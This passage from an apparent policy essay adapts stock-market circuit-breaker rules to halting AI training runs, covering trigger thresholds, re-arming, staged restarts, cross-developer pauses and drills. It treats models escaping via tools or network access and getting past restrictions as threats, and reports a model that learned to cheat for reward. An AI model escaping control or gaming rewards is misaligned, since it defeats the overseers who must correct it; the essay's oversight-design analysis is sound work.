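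Raising the trigger reduces false alarms but also reduces protection. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) measured this tradeoff in simulated markets with 400 AI trading agents. With the threshold at three standard deviations, an automatic control halted agents based on DeepSeek's model an average of 0.6 times per calm hour, compared with 0.2 times at five standard deviations. For agents based on Google's Gemini, the figures were 2.4 and 1.5, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another. Alaga and Schuett leave the trigger level for training halts open. They want it to be very high because a pause is so disruptive, but they also want it to catch every dangerous model.

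### Minimum times, levels and re-arming

A minimum halt gives staff time to investigate without pressure to restart as soon as one score improves. The right length depends on the slowest essential check. If a full set of tests takes two days and reviewing the results takes one, a halt shorter than three days would end before the review was finished. The exchanges chose 15 minutes by judgement, so that figure gives no guidance for training.

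The gap between levels should be large compared with the random error. In the 400-test example, suppose the lower trigger is 10% and the upper one is 11%. A model with a true rate of 10% would reach the upper trigger in more than a quarter of test sets, even though it had not become more dangerous. With the upper trigger at 15%, this would happen in about one set in a thousand. In China in 2016, the narrow gap may have caused a different problem by encouraging a rush to sell.

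Levels 1 and 2 of the market-wide rule can each halt trading only once a day, and they reset the next morning. Training has no daily close, so a daily reset would be arbitrary. A better condition for resetting a level is a series of good scores. Until then, the lower level would stay inactive, as it does in markets, but training could continue only under restrictions. Otherwise a developer could accept one short halt and then train freely until the run reached the higher level.

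Training rules should not copy the moving reference price for single stocks, which resets after each pause. Suppose a rule halts a run whenever the rate at which the model gets past restrictions has risen five percentage points since the last restart. If the rate starts at 5%, the rule halts the run at 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. By the fourth halt the model gets past restrictions five times as often as at the start, yet after a restart the rule would measure the next rise from 25%. If the halt levels were fixed, anyone who wanted a higher limit would have to defend it openly.

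A fixed level can also become outdated, as the point triggers of 1988 did. Evaluators may need to replace old tests or lower a limit on computation, but they should base these changes on evidence about risk, which a recent restart does not provide.

### An invented rule with two levels

The following rule is an example, and its numbers are not recommendations. Each morning, outside evaluators run 400 new tests and report the percentage in which the model gets past a restriction, rounded to a whole number. They can also test the model while its training is halted.

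- **Level 1:** at 10% or more, training stops for at least three days.
- **Reduced speed:** after three days, training restarts with half the computing power if that morning's score is below 10%. Otherwise it stays stopped until a morning when the score is below 10%.
- **Full speed:** the run returns to full power after two scores in a row of 7% or lower. Only then does Level 1 re-arm.
- **Level 2:** at 15% or more, training stops until outside reviewers approve a restart. They must publish a decision every two weeks.

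By contrast, a single threshold would stop training on any day with a score of 10% or more and restart it at full speed as soon as the score fell below 10%.

Over 20 days, the scores are 8, 9, 10, 9, 11, 9, 10, 8, 11, 9, 10, 9, 8, 10, 8, 7, 8, 6, 7 and 6. The first 14 average about 9.4, and an unchanging model could produce this much variation by chance. Engineers finish a repair on day 14, and the scores then fall. For simplicity, this example applies both rules to the same scores, although halting the run would affect them.

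The single threshold stops the run on days 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 14, for one day each time. The two-level rule stops it from day 3 to day 5, runs it at half speed from day 6 to day 18, and returns it to full speed on day 19.

| Rule | Restarts | Days stopped | Days at half speed | Full-speed days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Two levels | 1 | 3 | 13 | 9.5 |
| Two levels, with Level 1 re-arming at once | 3 | 10 | 6 | 13 |

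The two-level rule restarts the run once instead of six times, but the developer loses more training time. Two of the 9.5 lost days come after the repair, because the rule requires two low scores in a row. This requirement reduces the risk of restarting because of lucky scores, since a model with a true rate of 9.4% would score 7% or lower on two given mornings less than 1% of the time.

Whether the two-level rule is worth the extra lost training time depends on what the halts are for. Restarting from a checkpoint usually takes only minutes, so avoiding repeated stops and restarts saves little computing time. The main benefit is that staff get three uninterrupted days to investigate, compared with at most one under the single threshold. The effect on exposure is smaller. Between the first alarm and the repair, the two-level rule allows the equivalent of 4.5 full days of training, compared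 with six under the single threshold.

The last row of the table shows why re-arming matters. If Level 1 can fire again as soon as the run restarts, noise around 10% causes three halts and the run loses 13 days. The drawback of preventing these halts is that the run continues at half speed on mornings when the score is back at 10% or 11%.

The second level matters more when the danger is real. Suppose the daily scores are 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 15, 16, 15, 9 and 16, and the 9 comes from a software fault that made that day's tests too easy. Both rules stop the run on day 2. Under the single threshold, the run restarts at full speed on day 9 because of the faulty score. Under the two-level rule, the run reaches Level 2 on day 5, so it stays stopped until the reviewers approve a restart, which gives them a chance to notice the fault.

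### Restarting in stages

Gruetzemacher proposes that systems return in a "safe mode" for diagnostics and stay in it until people have fully verified that the threat is gone. Finke would raise a limit on computation in small steps. Both ideas resemble the New York Stock Exchange's staged reopening in 1914.

Perez describes a recent example with AI models already in use. On 12 June 2026 the US government, concerned about a way around the safeguards of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the workaround, the government checked the repair, and access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. No law required this sequence. It worked partly because there was one known fault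 to repair and test, which may not be true of a dangerous tendency learned in training.

Halving a run's computing power slows the model's progress, so evaluators can test it more often for each unit of training. It doesn't halve the danger of an escape, because a model needs only one working route out. Removing tools and network access in the first stage would protect against escape more than slowing the run would. A good restart could begin with reduced computing power and no tools or network access, then lift the two restrictions separately so that staff can tell which change caused any new problem.

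### Rushing before the trigger

Developers control the pace of a training run, so they could speed it up when a halt looks likely. With weekly tests, a developer that doubled its processors could fit up to two weeks' worth of training into the last week before the trigger fired. A rule can remove this advantage by requiring a test after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of days, so that doubling the processors would bring the next test forward.

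Market evidence is mixed, but it suggests that people rush mainly to avoid long closures. A short first halt with a known end would therefore give developers less reason to hurry than a possible stop of several months. Some may slow down, as well-informed traders seem to have done near US single-stock limits. A developer near a trigger could pause voluntarily to repair its safeguards, and this caution, unlike a trader's, would itself reduce the danger.

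Finke points to a rush when a halt ends. Developers who expect a limit to expire can use the halt to prepare for a burst of work, for example by buying chips and collecting training data. The first run after the halt might then be larger than any before it. Raising the permitted computation gradually would limit that burst, but someone would have to keep enforcing the limit after the halt had formally ended.

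### Stopping competitors together

US exchanges halt trading together so that selling can't move from one to another. AI developers have a similar problem, because a halt at one company gives its competitors time to catch up. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic thinks a credible slowdown would require several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

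Stock exchanges can coordinate a halt more easily than AI developers can. They share a data processor that sends the alert, and a regulator can punish any exchange that ignores it. In Europe, investors mostly wait for the main exchange to reopen even when other venues stay open, but a rival AI developer has no similar reason to wait when another developer halts training.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause, ranging from a voluntary one that relies on public pressure to one required by law. Developers would stop training and releasing models similar to the dangerous one, restrict access to those already in use, and hold back related research papers. Similarity could depend on the models' design, size, training data or computation, but Alaga and Schuett leave the exact test open. Even a trigger that measures danger well would be incomplete without such a test, because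 each developer could argue that its own model was different.

Voluntary cooperation has worked in an emergency, but it is fragile. Perez cites the Conficker computer worm, which spread from November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". In Alaga and Schuett's plan, an auditor that tests several developers' models could alert all of them when one model fails. This might also ease the problem with competition law. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, modelled on supervisors who work inside banks. They could check that each developer had stopped, but only at companies that let them in.

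If a network setting at one company lets a model escape, its competitors need to hear about it and check their own systems, but stopping all their runs would add little. This case is closer to a pause in one stock. A halt across companies makes more sense when a new training method gives several companies' models the same dangerous ability. Halt rules should therefore specify whether each trigger applies to one run, one developer or all developers, as market rules distinguish between single-stock pauses and market-wide halts.

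### Drills and near misses

Drills are the easiest part of the market rules to copy. Through testing, the exchanges found conflicting plans and a data fault before the first halts of 2020. AI developers also need practice, because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026 when the company needed it. Stopping 100,000 processors for half an hour, at $2 an hour each, costs $100,000, which is small compared with the cost of the run the drill protects. The drill should also cover the restart, including who approves it and which checkpoint the staff load.

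It should also cover the people who have to act. Perez recounts how riders at a Massachusetts station in February 2026 passed a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. An automatic trigger reduces the need for someone to intervene, but staff still have to act if it fails, and they need to know they are allowed to.

In March 2020 US exchanges opened a conference call with regulators before each halt began and kept it open until every stock had reopened, according to the SEC. AI developers could set up a similar line with evaluators and regulators. Exchanges also conduct a review after a 5% fall, and developers might do the same after any score within two points of a trigger, or after an alert that staff dismissed just before an automatic stop. Exchanges have six months to report on a halt, which would be too long for a company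 that trains several new models in that period.

Such reviews work best if other developers can learn from them. California and New York have passed laws requiring reports of serious AI incidents, but Perez notes that neither state publishes individual reports. Companies may also keep their halts private. Anthropic undid part of a model's training in February 2026 after finding that it had learned to cheat for reward, and froze some of its training environments in April, but disclosed neither until August. Until then, other developers could not check their own runs for the same problem.
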